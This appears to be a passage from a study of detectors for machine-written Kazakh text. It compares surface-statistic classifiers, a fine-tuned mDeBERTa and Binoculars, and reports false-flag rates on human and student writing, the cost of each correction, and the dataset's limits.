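Even after normalisation had removed the most obvious formatting cues, a logistic regression on only 23 surface statistics, including punctuation rates, the share of digits and the variation in sentence length, had an AUROC of 0.979. After calibration it caught 78.8% of machine texts, far more than Binoculars, though it also flagged 2.2% of human passages.

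| Cue before normalisation | Human passages | Machine passages | Generator with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-breaking hyphen | 0% | 3.8% | gpt-oss-120b, 41.7% |
| Bold markup | 0% | 3.9% | Gemma 4 26B, 10.2% |
| Separate title line | 0.9% | 2.4% | Gemma 4 26B, 6.7% |
| Ellipsis character | 2.2% | 0.3% | gpt-oss-120b, 1.3% |

The non-breaking hyphen looks like an ordinary hyphen but prevents a line break. Checking for it would identify many texts by gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, but almost none by other generators. It is therefore typical of one model, like Qwen's commas at the ends of lines in Korean poems.

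Sentence length was a broader cue, varying less in machine passages (standard deviation 4.1 words) than in human ones (6.3). Machine passages also used slightly more varied vocabulary, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found for ChatGPT's Chinese answers in 2023.

Some of this difference comes from the kinds of text Ozaman compared. The human passages are extracts from published web pages, while most of the machine passages are complete short compositions. For example, digits appeared in 86% of human passages and 28% of machine passages, probably because encyclopaedia articles and news reports are full of dates and quantities. A student's personal essay without numbers would look more machine-written by this measure. Ozaman therefore treats the detectors' rankings as an upper limit on how well they would do with real submissions.

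The fine-tuned detector, calibrated mDeBERTa, also flagged human passages without digits more often than the rest (2.4% versus 0.6%). It flagged only five of the 209 passages without digits, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Nearly half of those 209 passages came from the student reports and essays, and the detector made errors more often on the kind of writing that schools check.

### What the fixes cost

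Ozaman added several corrections to mDeBERTa, one after another. Training it on Latin-script versions and look-alike letters made it depend less on the alphabet. Shortening many human training passages to the length of machine ones made it rely less on shortness as a sign of machine writing. Separate thresholds for texts of different lengths then reduced false flags on short texts. Finally, Ozaman combined the classifier with Binoculars and flagged a text if either detector's score exceeded its threshold. The first two columns of figures show false flags, and the other four show machine texts caught.

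| Version | Human flagged | 50-word human flagged | Four training generators | 50-word machine texts | KazLLM | Sherkala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 85.9% | 85.3% |
| Calibrated | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 67.5% | 47.1% | 62.7% |
| With script conversion and training | 0.8% | 5.6% | 99.7% | 95.7% | 48.2% | 68.0% |
| With length-matched training | 1.9% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 94.2% | 48.2% | 69.3% |
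| With thresholds by length | 1.9% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 67.3% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| With Binoculars | 0.9% | 1.0% | 85.2% | 41.1% | 57.6% | 65.3% |

Calibration protected honest writers but left about half of KazLLM's texts undetected. Adding Binoculars helped with the two Kazakh models because it made different mistakes from the classifier. The combination caught 27 of their texts that the classifier alone had missed, and missed 14 that the classifier had caught. This net gain of 13 texts out of 160 could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The combination also caught many fewer texts by the four training generators, because a single limit on false flags had to cover both detectors.

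On ordinary full-length Cyrillic passages, the plain calibrated classifier did better overall than the final combination. If 50 of 1,000 submissions were machine-written, about 14% of the classifier's flags would be wrong, compared with 17% of the combination's, and the classifier would catch five more of the machine-written texts. The combination makes more sense where students write in both alphabets or use Kazakh-built models.

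Training on output from KazLLM and Sherkala raised the calibrated classifier's detection rate to 76.5% for KazLLM and 80.0% for Sherkala. But when Ozaman also applied the script and length corrections, these rates fell to 41.2% and 44.0%, and detection of the four original generators fell to 64.8%. Results varied considerably between training runs with the same recipe, so Ozaman averaged three runs for each version.

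Whether it is a mistake to flag human writing that a model has polished depends partly on policy. The final combination flagged 9.0% of such passages, about ten times its rate for untouched human writing. Under a rule like China's national guide, which allows help with wording, those flags would be false accusations.

### Limits of the Kazakh study

Many of the human passages were poor examples of human writing. After completing the dataset, Ozaman, a native speaker, checked 52 of them and judged only 33 to be sound. Twelve were broken or cut off, five read like machine translation, and two were website boilerplate or partly Russian. Among student reports and essays, only six of 13 were sound. When the results are weighted by the size of each source, about a third of the human passages were defective, and some may not have been written by humans.

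Of the 33 passages without these defects, TMR flagged 28 (85%) and Fakespot flagged nine (27%). These rates are close to those on the full test, so the defects don't explain the public detectors' errors. The more precise figures, such as the calibrated rate of 0.8%, are less certain. That rate describes public web text, defects included. It could be different for clean student essays, since the 391 passages used to set the threshold included no student writing.

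The student essays also came from websites, whose publishers may have edited or compiled them, and covered only three groups of topics. Ozaman chose the final combination of detectors after seeing test results, which could make that combination look better than it is. It flagged 1.5% of human texts on separate development passages, compared with 0.9% in the test.

Ozaman released the detector with its measured error rates and advises users to discuss a flag with the writer instead of treating it as proof. A school that wants to use the detector would first need to test it on its own students' earlier work, in the same subjects and at the same lengths. With a few hundred essays, the school could distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from 10%, but not from 2%.
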